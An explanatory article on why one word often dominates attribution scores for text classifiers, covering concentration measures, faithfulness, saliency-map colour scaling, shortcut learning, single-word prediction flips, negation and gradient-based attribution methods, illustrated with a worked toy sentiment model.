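# When one word dominates the explanation of a text classifier

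## Word-importance scores and what it means for one word to dominate

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam, abusive or harmless, or favourable and unfavourable film reviews. Most classifiers today are neural networks with millions of parameters or more, and nobody can tell from the parameters why a particular review was classified as favourable. Researchers have therefore built methods that score each word of a text by its importance to the result. Quite often a single word gets most of the total score. If the words of a review are shaded so that darker red means a higher score, "superb" may appear in deep red in a sentence praising the acting, while the other words stay almost white.

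When a single word is highlighted in red, the classifier may depend on that word, or the scoring method may have given it credit that belongs elsewhere. The picture looks the same in either case, so telling the two cases apart requires other evidence. A scoring method can also hide a word that matters a great deal.

### From tokens to a probability

A classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It then looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that represents it. The network's layers combine the embeddings to produce a logit, the raw score for a class, which has no upper or lower limit. A last step turns the logit into a probability. With two classes, a single logit z is enough, and the probability of the positive class is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a logit of 0 gives a probability of one half.

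A toy model makes this easy to check by hand. It adds 3 to the positive logit if the text contains "superb", subtracts 1 if the text contains "thin", and ignores every other word. For the sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", the logit is 3 − 1 = 2, and the probability that the review is positive is 0.881. The toy model has no embeddings or meaningful layers, but its weights show directly how each word affects the logit, which a real network's weights do not. Anyone can therefore check whether a scoring method gives the right answer for the toy model.

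An attribution is a number that a method gives to each token to express its importance for the model's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the full set of attributions as a vector that divides credit or blame for one prediction among the input's features. For several classes, it takes the logit of one chosen class as the quantity to explain. In the toy model, the natural attributions are the weights themselves: 3 for "superb", −1 for "thin" and 0 for the other seven words. A saliency map shows the text with each token shaded by its attribution.

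Attribution methods for text fall mostly into two families. Gradient-based methods measure how steeply the output changes when a token's embedding changes slightly. Deletion-based methods, such as leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values, remove or mask words and measure how much the output changes. Both kinds involve choices that a saliency map does not show. Deleting a word requires deciding what to put in its place, and many methods need a baseline, a "no information" input to compare with the real one. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they want researchers to report those assumptions along with the saliency map.

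### Measuring how concentrated the scores are

A dominant word is one whose attribution is far larger in absolute size than that of any other word in the text. There is no agreed threshold for "far larger", but several numbers can measure dominance. The simplest is the top-word share, which is the largest absolute attribution in the text divided by the sum of all absolute attributions. In the example, it is 3/(3 + 1) = 3/4.

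The division comes from *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020), which calls each feature's share of the absolute total its fractional contribution. Dividing by the plain sum would give "superb" 3/2, or 150% of the logit, because "thin" has a negative score. Counting only the positive scores would give "superb" 100%. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the positive total. It scores vocabulary tokens by their link to a unit inside a language model and measures concentration as the top few tokens' share of that total. Two papers can therefore correctly report 75% and 100% for the same scores.

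The top-word share doesn't show whether a second word scores as high as the first, so the gap between the top two scores is worth reporting with it. Suppose one text has two words with scores of 3 and 3, and another has four words with scores of 3, 1, 1 and 1. The top-word share is one half in both, but the gap is 0 in the first text, where no word dominates, and 2 in the second. In the running example the gap is also 2, or half of the absolute total.

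Two further measures take in the whole list of scores.

| Measure | Definition | "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" |
|---|---|---|
| Top-word share | Largest absolute attribution divided by the sum of all of them | 3/4 |
| Gap | Largest absolute attribution minus the second largest | 2 |
| Gini index | Unevenness of the absolute attributions: 0 if all are equal, close to 1 if one word holds everything | 0.83 |
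| Entropy | −Σ p ln p, where p is each word's share of the absolute total: 0 if one word holds everything, largest if all are equal | 0.56, out of a possible 2.20 |

The Gini index is better known as a measure of income inequality, but Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) used it in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* to measure how sparse attributions are. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) apply it to text classifiers in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, and the value in the table follows their formula. The index depends on the number of neutral words in a text. Removing the seven neutral words from the example, which leaves only "thin" and "superb", lowers the index from 0.83 to 0.25, although the classifier treats the two versions identically. The top-word share and the entropy do not change. A difference in Gini values between a tweet and a full-length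 review therefore reflects length as well as dominance.

Bhatt and colleagues chose entropy as their measure, and *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) applies it to token scores. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* uses a variant that first passes the raw scores through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares adding up to 1. Applied to the toy scores, a softmax gives "superb" 73% but "thin" about 1%, less than the 4% it gives each "the" and "is". Because the softmax ranks −1 below 0, a word that counts against the prediction comes out as less important than a word that doesn't affect it.

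None of these numbers measures whether the scores are correct. If a faulty method gave the 3 to "acting" and the −1 to "plot", the top-word share would be 3/4, the gap would be 2, and the Gini index and entropy would exactly match those of the correct attributions. Bhatt and colleagues give a more extreme example, though to make a different point. They compare two explanations of a model with two features, one with scores (−1, 0) and the other with scores (0, 1). Both have an entropy of zero, which means they are as concentrated as possible, but they disagree completely about which feature matters.

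The literature often treats concentration as a merit. Bhatt and colleagues list low complexity, by which they mean low entropy, among three desirable properties of an explanation, and Dhaini and colleagues count a high Gini index as better than a low one. They reason, fairly, that a short explanation is easier to take in, and both groups measure faithfulness separately. But even the link between concentration and ease of reading is partly an assumption. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of such criteria, notes that entropy is convenient to compute but may not match what people find complex.

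### Three claims that a bright word invites

A person who sees "superb" in deep red and every other word in white is likely to conclude that the scores are concentrated on "superb", that the model relies on it, and that this reliance is a fault. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

A model relies on a word if the word has a causal effect on the model's output, alone or together with other words. The toy model relies on "superb" because removing it from the sentence lowers the logit from 2 to −1 and the probability from 0.881 to 0.269, which flips the predicted class. The model does not rely on "acting" at all, even if a faulty method gives that word a high score. Scores can therefore be concentrated on a word that the model does not rely on. Sarpong and Commey also warn against treating attributions as causal effects. They argue that most attribution methods compute associations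 relative to a chosen reference, and that these associations become causal effects only under assumptions that authors rarely state.

How concentrated the scores are can also depend on the scoring method. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, propose a gradient-based method with an adjustable setting called temperature. A low temperature concentrates the attribution on the few features with the largest gradients, while a high one spreads it almost evenly. They varied the temperature from 0.001 to 1,000 without changing the trained image classifiers they tested it on. Because their experiments used images, they don't measure how much the top word's share would change in a text classifier.

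Concentration can also come from the model. Chalasani and colleagues kept the attribution method fixed and compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the model learns from examples altered slightly to mislead it. The adversarially trained models had clearly sparser attributions, with little or no loss of accuracy, on small image datasets and on two tabular datasets, one of which describes spam emails. Together with the temperature experiment, this means that a high top-word share is a reason to look further but does not show where the concentration came from.

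A classifier can also rely heavily on one word without being at fault. GECO, one of the datasets that Dhaini and colleagues use, consists of pairs of sentences that are identical except for their gendered words, such as "She is cynically false about her childhood" and the same sentence with "he" and "his". The task is to classify the gender. The rest of the sentence appears once with each label, so a classifier must rely on the gendered words to get both halves of a pair right, and it is correct to do so. The five models they fine-tuned averaged more than 97% accuracy when the whole sentence shared one gender. The same researchers also had models predict from short text records whether an offender would offend again, with "male" or "female" as one item in the record. Heavy reliance on that word would be cause for alarm in this second task.

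Whether reliance on a word is a fault depends on what the classifier is for, which can't be determined from a score computed from the model. The answer may also differ from sentence to sentence. "Superb" is decent evidence of a favourable review, and a model that ignored it would be a poor one. But the toy model relies on it just as much in "A superb trailer for a dreadful film", which it wrongly classifies as favourable, with a logit of 3 and a probability of 0.953. It makes this error because it has learned nothing about "dreadful" and cannot connect "superb" to the trailer.

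### Faithful scores and convincing ones

Attributions are supposed to help with the second claim, that the model relies on the word. Faithfulness is the degree to which attributions match what the model relies on, while plausibility is how convincing they are to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers kept confusing the two, which they thought was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

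Bhatt and colleagues propose measuring faithfulness by replacing a set of words with a baseline and recording how much the output falls. They repeat this for many sets of the same size, then compute the correlation between the fall in output and the sum of the replaced words' attributions. In the toy model, removing one word at a time gives a correlation of exactly 1 for the correct attributions (3 for "superb", −1 for "thin") and about −0.05 for the faulty method that credits "acting" and "plot". The test therefore separates these two sets of scores, which the concentration measures could not do. It is less decisive on a real network because the result depends on the baseline and on which words are removed together.

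The toy model also makes attribution methods look better than they are. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that heatmaps rest on what they call the linearity assumption, that the parts of an input contribute to the result independently of one another. They report that researchers work with this assumption, without endorsing it themselves. The toy model satisfies it by construction, but a classifier that handles "not superb" properly does not, because the contribution of "superb" depends on the word before it, and one number per word cannot express that. Partly for this reason, they expect no method to be faithful in every case and ask for a graded standard, under which a method might be faithful enough for one task or kind of input but not for another.

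Jacovi and Goldberg argue against testing faithfulness by asking people whether the highlighted words make sense, because anyone who could judge this would already understand the model and need no explanation. They also distrust tests that measure whether people do a task better when they are given the explanations. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the classifier when the system highlights content words, and their performance would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its output.

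"Superb" is an awkward case because a human reader would pick it too, so a map that highlights it looks right whether or not it is faithful to the model. If the model had relied on the full stop, a faithful map would have looked wrong.

### Colour scaling, and what readers make of the map

The scores are then converted into colours for the reader. A common method divides every score by the largest one in the text, so the top word always gets full colour. In the example, "superb" is at 100% and "thin" at 33%. If the toy model's weight for "superb" is raised from 3 to 12 and the weight for "thin" stays the same, "thin" still takes 1 off the logit, but its colour fades from 33% to 8%. That is close to invisible on a white page, so a reader would conclude that the model ignores the word.

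The same scaling can also make weak effects look strong. If the weights were 0.03 and −0.01, the saliency map would be identical to the original, with "superb" in full colour, but the probability would be 0.505, almost an even split between the two classes.

Most of the explicit discussion of this problem comes from work on images. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, warns that outliers among the raw scores can make a scaled map uninformative, because everything else ends up looking about equally important. *LibraGrad* (2024) divides by the 99th percentile of the scores instead of the maximum, which works for an image with many patches but hardly helps with a nine-word sentence, where the 99th percentile is nearly the same as the top score. It also discards negative scores, which would erase "thin" from the example. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) takes absolute values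 before scaling each map to the range from 0 to 1, which would keep "thin" visible but hide the fact that it counts against the prediction. A simple remedy for text is to divide by the largest score in the whole dataset, so that a given shade means the same thing in every sentence. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) did this for their own displays in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, where the largest score was 0.405.

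Even when the colours represent the scores accurately, people do not judge a word's importance by its shade alone. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short English sentences each, taken from online reviews, with the words shaded in red. The participants believed the shading showed how a sentiment classifier worked, but it was random, so that the researchers could study how people read the colours without the influence of a real model. Participants rated how important they thought one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7, which produced 7,500 ratings. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that estimates a separate curve for each factor (colour, word length, position and so on) while allowing for differences between individual raters.

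Colour had by far the largest effect, as it should. But other things that ought to have been irrelevant shifted the ratings too:

- Longer words got higher ratings, up to a length of about eight characters, after which the ratings fell again. The researchers suspect that the initial rise comes from the larger patch of colour behind a longer word.
- Words with strong sentiment, positive or negative, got higher ratings than neutral words of the same colour. The researchers read this as people answering an easier question, namely which words they themselves would have used to judge the review.
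- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- A word's rank within its sentence mattered in addition to its own colour, so that the same shade counted for less when other words were darker.

Participants' comments illustrate the second effect. One participant gave the full stop in "Room was amazing." a 3, despite its red shading, because they could not see why a full stop would matter. Another looked at a very pale surname and supposed that the model had probably not noticed it. Under colour scaling, a pale word has a small score relative to the others, but this participant took it to have no score at all.

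The effect of word length is well supported. It appeared again in a German study with a fact-checking task and in a third study that used real attributions instead of random ones, and Jacovi and colleagues also found it on Wikipedia sentences. The effect of sentiment is less certain, since it was significant only in the first study, and the third study tested for it without finding it. If it is real, it makes words like "superb" seem more important to readers than their colour warrants. All the participants were laypeople, so researchers who look at saliency maps every day may read them differently.

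The 2023 study also found that neighbouring words affect how important a word seems. With random shading, a word next to a darker, unrelated word was rated lower than it would have been on its own colour alone. A moderately shaded word could be rated higher if it formed a phrase with a darker word on its left, as in "New York". The direction of these effects changed somewhat with real attributions. In a text with one dominant word, contrast with that word would make the surrounding words look even less relevant than scaling already does.

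Schuff and colleagues also drew the scores as bars, separate from the text. This removed the effect of word length but not the effect of rank, though they had expected it to remove both. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), a study with medical documents, participants consistently found bars less useful than other ways of marking the words. But in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), where the task was to spot fake reviews, the great majority of participants judged word highlighting negatively. One of them asked for a short note beside each highlight explaining why the word was relevant.

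## How a classifier comes to depend on a single word

The toy model relies on "superb" because someone gave the word a weight of 3. A trained classifier gets its weights from labelled examples, and training often makes it rely on a single word in much the same way, without anyone intending it.

### Why training favours strong words

The simplest trained text classifier is a linear bag-of-words model. Like the toy model, it ignores word order and adds up one weight per word. Its logit is z = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ, where xⱼ is 1 if word j occurs in the text and 0 otherwise, wⱼ is that word's weight, and b is a constant. Training starts with every weight at zero and processes one labelled text at a time, changing the weight of every word in that text by an amount proportional to y − p. Here y is the correct label (1 for favourable, 0 for unfavourable) and p is the model's current probability for "favourable".

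Suppose 100 training texts contain "superb" and no other word that indicates the writer's opinion, and 95 of them are favourable. At the start, p is 0.5 for all of them. The loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce, is −ln of the probability assigned to the correct label, and it averages 0.693. The best weight for "superb" is ln(95/5), or 2.94, which raises p to 0.95 and cuts the average loss to 0.199, so adjusting this one weight removes about 70% of the loss.

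That leaves little error for other words to reduce. If "touching" appears only in favourable texts that also contain "superb", each such text now changes the weight of "touching" by 0.05 units, compared with 0.5 at the start. Frequent and reliable words therefore reach large weights early, and the weights of words that appear with them grow slowly afterwards. The effect is stronger in short texts. A sentence of twenty words often has only one that indicates the verdict, so the model must either give that word most of the weight or misclassify the sentence.

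In a linear model this dominance is real, because deleting a word changes the logit by exactly that word's weight, whatever else the text contains. But the weights depend on which words appeared together in training. If "superb" and "performance" always occurred together, they would get identical updates and end up with weights of about 1.47 each, so neither would dominate. An attribution of 1.47 for "performance" would be faithful to that model, even though it would seem odd given what the word means in English.

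### What survives when the words are shuffled

Most current language models are transformers, whose attention layers update each token's vector with a mixture of the other tokens' vectors. "Superb" can therefore contribute differently after "truly" than after "hardly", instead of always adding the same weight. Whether a trained transformer classifier uses this ability depends on whether doing so lowers the loss.

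In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested how much classifiers rely on word order, using SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They trained three classifiers, built on the language model BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and ALBERT. For each classifier, they took sentences it had labelled correctly, balanced the two classes, shuffled the words at random and ran the classifier again. Averaged over ten shuffles and three classifiers, 84.04% of the predictions stayed correct, where guessing would give 50%. When they shuffled blocks of three words, 90.56% stayed correct. One classifier labelled "the film 's performances are thrilling" positive with a confidence of 1.00, and did the same for three scrambled versions.

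Models with the same architecture use word order when the task requires it, but SST-2 mostly doesn't. When the words were shuffled, the accuracy of classifiers trained to recognise grammatical sentences fell to 50.69%. Pham and colleagues also first trained RoBERTa to spot sentences in which two words had swapped places, then trained it on SST-2 as usual. The extra step made it more sensitive to shuffling (76.97% of predictions stayed correct, against 84.26% without it), but its accuracy on normal sentences averaged 94.22%, slightly below the standard 94.50%.

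However, shuffling keeps every word in the sentence, so a classifier that adds up small contributions from ten words would pass the test as easily as one that depends on "thrilling" alone. Even if word order hardly matters, showing that one word decides the prediction requires separate evidence.

### The 60% estimate

Pham and colleagues looked for that evidence in 523 SST-2 sentences that the RoBERTa classifier had labelled correctly in all five shuffles. They used LIME to find the top word in each sentence, meaning the one with the highest estimated importance. LIME estimates a word's importance from the classifier's outputs on many randomly masked copies of the sentence. They then looked up the top words in a lexicon of positive and negative words, which contained 300 of the 523. All 174 sentences with a positive top word were positive, and 119 of the 126 with a negative top word were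 negative. They concluded from these rates, the label distribution and the model's accuracy that the top word alone could predict the labels of at least 60% of the SST-2 development set.

Their counts support a smaller number. The top word matched the label in 174 + 119 = 293 sentences, and the development set has 872, which makes 34%. To get near 60%, one has to assume that the 223 words missing from the lexicon predict the label as well as the 300 words in it, and even then the result is about 59%. A second, larger lexicon in their appendix casts doubt on the assumption. It covers 113 more of the top words but adds only 74 correct matches, when coin-tossing would have added about 56. (The two lexicons may also disagree about some words, so this comparison is rough.)

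The method for choosing the top word is a bigger problem. LIME scores words by how much they support the predicted label, and every prediction in this sample was correct, so the top word is always the one that most supports the correct label. For example, if the classifier calls "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" positive, LIME ranks "superb" first and the lexicon agrees. If the classifier calls it negative, "thin" may come first, but the sentence is left out of the sample. The method also can't label a new sentence without running the classifier first. The sample also excludes sentences whose labels changed under shuffling, where a single word is least likely to be enough.

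Pham and colleagues did not test reliance directly, by deleting the top word or by giving the classifier only that word. It is still plausible that SST-2 classifiers depend heavily on a few words, and the shuffling results are consistent with that. But I would not rely much on the 60% figure.

### Flipping a prediction with one word

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, did intervene on the text, replacing one word at a time and recording whether the predicted class changed. Let D⁺ be the set of texts x, with labels y, that a classifier f gets right, and let S(x, w) be all the texts that result from replacing one word of x, at any position, with the word w. The single-word flip capability of w is the share of texts that w can flip from at least one position:

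κ(w) = |{(x, y) ∈ D⁺ : f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in S(x, w)}| / |D⁺|

The classifier's robustness to single-word changes is one minus the average of κ over the vocabulary V:

ρ = 1 − (1/|V|) Σ κ(w)

A ρ of 90% means that in 90% of text-word pairs, the word cannot change the text's classification, whatever position it is put in. Trying every word in every position took 197 hours of computing on one dataset and 115 on another. For the remaining datasets, Xu and colleagues used a faster search that can miss changes in classification, so those values of ρ are upper limits.

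| Dataset (BERT classifier) | ρ | Average κ |
|---|---|---|
| AG, news articles by topic | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| MR, film reviews | 83.8% | 16.2% |
| SST-2, film-review sentences | at most 74.7% | at least 25.3% |
| HATE, hate speech | at most 72.6% | at least 27.4% |

An average word from the vocabulary, put in the right place, can therefore change the classifier's prediction for at least a quarter of the SST-2 sentences. This BERT classifier was only 80.6% accurate on SST-2, while the one Pham and colleagues trained reached 92.09%. The predictions of a more accurate classifier might be harder to change.

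On MR, the strongest 0.1% of words could flip as many as 49.4% of the reviews. More surprisingly, 95% of the vocabulary could flip at least 12.4% of them, although most of BERT's vocabulary is neutral words and word fragments. The toy model suggests why. Its classification of the sentence with the thin plot flips once "superb" is removed, so almost any replacement would flip it. The high minimum on MR may thus largely reflect reviews whose classification already depended on one word, while the highest values reflect the influence of the inserted word. The formula for κ doesn't separate these two effects.

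κ also ignores meaning, so it counts flips that should happen, as when "dreadful" replaces "superb", along with unwarranted ones. To find the unwarranted flips, Xu and colleagues built an attack that accepts a substitution only if the new sentence stays close in meaning to the old one, as measured by a sentence-embedding model. The attack succeeded on 93.5% of the MR reviews that BERT had classified correctly, and human annotators judged that 93% of the altered reviews kept their original label. In the news data, inserting "online" repeatedly changed the predicted label from business to technology.

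Further training on altered sentences raised ρ on SST-2 from 74.7% to 90.0%, while accuracy fell from 80.6% to 79.3%. Two classifiers can therefore be about equally accurate but differ greatly in how easily a single word changes their predictions.

### "Not bad" and "not good"

Negation is hard for a classifier that adds up a weight for each word. Such a classifier needs a negative weight for "not" to get both "good" and "not good" right, but a positive one to get both "bad" and "not bad" right. No single weight can do both, so a classifier that handles all four must respond to how the words are combined.

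Lu and Datta (2022), in *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models*, examined whether sentiment classifiers use the position of "not". A word's ordinary Shapley value is its average effect on the output when it is added to different subsets of the other words. Their version gives a sentence of n words 2n scores, one for the presence of each word and one for its position. They remove a word by masking it, and remove its position by randomly swapping the word with others whose positions they have also removed. If a classifier ignores order, all its position scores are zero. On artificial number sequences for which they knew the right answer, their scores for a transformer had a correlation of 0.96 with that answer, while gradient-based scores reached 0.40 at best.

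Lu and Datta applied the method to four classifiers trained on SST-2: BERT, a smaller version called DistilBERT, RoBERTa, and StructBERT, whose training includes putting words back in order. Each classifier was right on at least 99% of simple template sentences such as "The movie is not good". In every classifier, the position scores for "not" and "bad" in "not bad" were high, while the scores for "not good" were smaller. In BERT and DistilBERT, the scores for "not good" were negligible. Lu and Datta's explanation is that "not" is itself a negative word to these models, so adding it to "good" already gives the right answer without the models having to learn the order.

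These scores come from one example sentence of each kind, but a larger test supports them. Lu and Datta appended phrases such as "not gonna lie" to plain statements, producing sentences like "The movie is good not gonna lie". Accuracy on the positive sentences fell to 0.85 for BERT and DistilBERT and stayed at 1.0 for the other two. Moving the phrases to the front restored accuracy to at least 0.99, and adding a comma before "not" restored it to 0.99 for BERT and 0.96 for DistilBERT. The errors therefore arise mainly when "not" comes right after "good", rather than from the meaning of phrases like "not as expected", which are arguably not neutral.

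Newer models still have this problem. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that large language models (LLMs) are much less accurate on negated prompts than on affirmative ones, although negation does change their outputs. Disabling components that the study identifies as shortcuts improved accuracy on the negated prompts. The study scores prompt completions, so it bears on review classification only indirectly.

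### Meaning and shortcuts

A classifier can soundly rely on a word that carries the meaning it is supposed to detect, as "superb" usually does, but relying on a word that just happened to appear with a label in the training data is a shortcut. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) is named after one such word, a place name that helps a classifier detect fake reviews for no obvious reason.

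Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, found another by grouping reviews according to their highest-scoring words. They took 2,500 reviews from the IMDB film-review dataset that a BERT classifier had labelled negative. In one of the five groups, the top terms were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". These came from explicit ratings such as "4/10", which at least 12% of IMDB reviews contain. A rating is excellent evidence of the writer's opinion, but a classifier that relies on ratings has learned less about the language of reviews than its accuracy suggests, and many texts have no rating to use. Because "4/10" takes up several tokens, the classifier may rely heavily on a rating without any single token dominating the saliency map.

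Some shortcuts do harm. In the same study, a classifier for abusive comments gave "This is disrespectful to gay and all other people" a 0.85 probability of being toxic. The word "gay" often triggers such predictions, even in comments that defend gay people.

In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the odds that the second sentence contradicts the first are 2.86 times higher when "never" appears, but this correlation alone does not prove that a classifier such as BERT uses the word. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests whether classifiers rely on such patterns by editing the text. One LLM proposes surface patterns, and statistical tests select those associated with a label. Another LLM then rewrites texts to remove the pattern while preserving their meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, it counts as relying on the pattern. On MNLI, this method confirmed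 reliance on 9 of 10 patterns for BERT and 6 for RoBERTa.

On sentiment data it confirmed none. A classifier could still rely heavily on "superb", because an edit that preserves the meaning has to replace it with a word like "excellent", and a classifier that responds to either word will not change its prediction. Reliance on ratings could also go undetected, since a review that loses its "3/10" usually still contains plenty of complaints.

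### Penalising the highest-scoring tokens

If classifiers fail on unfamiliar kinds of text because they rely on shortcuts, discouraging that reliance during training should help. Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, tried this with RoBERTa. At each training step, their method computes a gradient-based attribution for every token, flags the tokens with roughly the top quarter of attributions in each text, and adds a penalty proportional to the average squared attribution of the flagged tokens. An optional second penalty compares the text with a copy in which other words replace the flagged ones.

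They trained on three of four domains (IMDB, Amazon products, hotels and Sentiment140, a set of tweets) and tested on the fourth, with eight random seeds. Their main measure was the gap in F1, a score that combines precision and recall, between the training domains and the new one. Tweets were by far the hardest target:

| Training method | Gap on tweets |
|---|---|
| Attribution penalty | 0.244 |
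| Same method without the attribution penalty | 0.260 |
| Same method with randomly chosen tokens | 0.261 |
| Invariant risk minimisation, an established rival | 0.238 |

The improvement over random tokens is about the size of the variation between seeds, and the confidence intervals for the new method and the best competing method overlap. The gap was 0.271 for ordinary RoBERTa and 0.240 for ordinary BERT, but those models were trained on one domain at a time, so their results aren't directly comparable. On the three review domains, the variants with and without the penalty hardly differed.

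Harkare and colleagues also show saliency maps in which ordinary RoBERTa highlights user handles, numbers and slang, while the maps for their model are much flatter. These maps are weaker evidence than they seem, because the penalty acts directly on the kind of score they display and should flatten them whether or not the classifier relies less on the handles. The method also can't distinguish a handle from "superb", since it flags whatever scores highest. Their earlier attempt to predict the gap from how much attributions change between domains failed, with correlations of 0.21, 0.007 and 0.04 in three versions.

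### Large language models as classifiers

Many people now classify text by prompting or fine-tuning an LLM, but there is less evidence on whether these classifiers rely on single words. *Linguistically Informed Graph Model and Semantic Contrastive Learning* (2026), a study of short Korean texts, reports scores of around 0.79 to 0.90 for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B on two sentiment datasets. It links their success to the datasets' heavy dependence on surface word cues. This is an interpretation of the accuracy figures, since a model that used the full meaning of every sentence would also score well.

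*Whether, Not Which* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It used probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, to detect emotion in clinical vignettes written without emotion keywords. The probes scored between 0.93 and 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LLMs evidently don't need a word like "sad" to register sadness. They may still rely on such a word when it is present, which the probes did not measure.

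The closest thing to a deletion test comes from work on reasoning. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) removed one word at a time from the text an LLM was working with and checked whether its most probable next word changed. In one case, deleting "and" changed the most probable next word from "complete" to "significant". Their probabilities had been close, at 14.4% and 12.1%, so a small shift was enough to reverse their order. A sentiment prediction with a wide margin would be harder to overturn.

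They then asked the same models whether deleting each of these pivotal words would change the prediction. The models wrongly answered no for 10.7% to 79.7% of the words, depending on the model and dataset. If the same holds for classification, asking an LLM which word decided its verdict is a poor substitute for deleting the word and checking whether the verdict changes.

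## How gradient-based scores exaggerate or hide a strong word

Deleting words one at a time takes a separate run of the classifier for each word. Gradient-based methods usually need much less computation because they score all the tokens together. They find the slope of the output f with respect to each number in the input using backpropagation, the calculation also used to adjust a network's weights during training. These slopes make up the gradient. A token's embedding contains hundreds of numbers (768 in the standard version of BERT), so each token has hundreds of slopes, which a method has to turn into one attribution.

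### Sensitivity and contribution

The gradient norm is the length of a token's vector of slopes. If eᵢⱼ is the j-th number in the embedding of token i, the norm is

‖∇ᵢf‖ = √( Σⱼ (∂f/∂eᵢⱼ)² )

The gradient norm measures sensitivity, the fastest rate at which the output can change when the word's embedding moves a tiny distance in any direction. The direction of fastest change may not lead towards a real word. Because the norm is never negative, it also can't show whether a word supports the prediction or counts against it.

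Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products:

eᵢ · ∇ᵢf = Σⱼ eᵢⱼ · ∂f/∂eᵢⱼ

Gradient times input estimates a word's contribution as the amount the output would fall if the word's embedding shrank to zero and the gradient stayed constant throughout. A negative score means the output would rise instead.

The toy model shows how much the two scores can differ. Suppose each word's embedding has a value along one direction of length 1, and the model adds up these values: 3 for "superb", −1 for "thin" and 0 for the other seven words. Gradient times input gives these same numbers. The gradient norm is 1 for all nine words, because a small step along that direction changes the logit equally wherever it happens. The top-word share is 75% with gradient times input but 11% with the gradient norm, although "superb" decides the prediction.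 The norm correctly measures sensitivity, but it contains no information about which word occupies the position.

Some researchers use other summaries of the slopes, such as their mean or the sum of their absolute values. The mean can be negative, but its sign only describes what happens when every number in the embedding rises by the same small amount, which has no obvious meaning for a word. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) compares several of these scores on one review. All of them rank "questionable" as highly important, but among the gradient scores only gradient times input marks it as negative.

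People who look at a saliency map usually want to know what would happen if a word were removed, which is a large change to the input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that a gradient predicts the effect only if the model is roughly linear over the whole change. Ordinary training does not encourage this linearity.

### Saturation

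Saturation is the plainest case in which a gradient fails to predict a large change. Let a and b be 1 if two particular words are present and 0 if they are absent, and let the output be

f = min(1, 2a + 0.2b)

With both words present, the sum is 2.2, so the output is capped at 1. Small changes to a or b don't change the output, so both gradients are 0. The gradient norm and gradient times input are therefore 0 for both words, even though removing the first word would lower the output from 1 to 0.2.

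Saturation can also make a weak word look dominant. If the limit applies only to the first word, so that f = min(1, 2a) + 0.2b, the gradient is 0 for a and 0.2 for b. The second word gets 100% of the score, but removing it lowers the output by only 0.2, while removing the first lowers it by 1. A saliency map of this model would highlight the wrong word without any visible sign of the error.

### Integrated gradients

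Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat this failure as disqualifying. They require that if an input differs from the baseline in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. Their method, integrated gradients, meets the requirement by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline to the input instead of at the input alone. If b is the baseline and e the real input, the score of token i is

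IGᵢ = Σⱼ (eᵢⱼ − bᵢⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(e − b))/∂eᵢⱼ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, every embedding moves in a straight line from its baseline value to its real value. The integral averages each slope over this path, and the factor in front multiplies that average by the change from baseline to real value. The scores of all the tokens then add up to f(e) − f(b), a property called completeness.

In the first saturation example, with a baseline of a = b = 0, the sum 2a + 0.2b equals 2.2α along the path and reaches the limit at α = 1/2.2 ≈ 0.45. Up to that point the slopes are 2 and 0.2, and afterwards they are 0. The strong word is therefore visible again, with a score of 2/2.2 ≈ 0.91, while the weak word scores 0.2/2.2 ≈ 0.09. The two scores add up to 1.

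Software replaces the integral with an average over m equally spaced points. Sarpong and Commey note that with a single point and a zero baseline, the method is gradient times input. In this example, one or two points still give 0 for both words, ten give 0.80 and 0.08, and fifty give 0.88 and 0.088. The correct total is known to be 1, so the shortfall is easy to detect, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check it. They found that 20 to 300 points were enough in most cases to get within 5% of the correct total, though their translation model needed 100 to 1,000.

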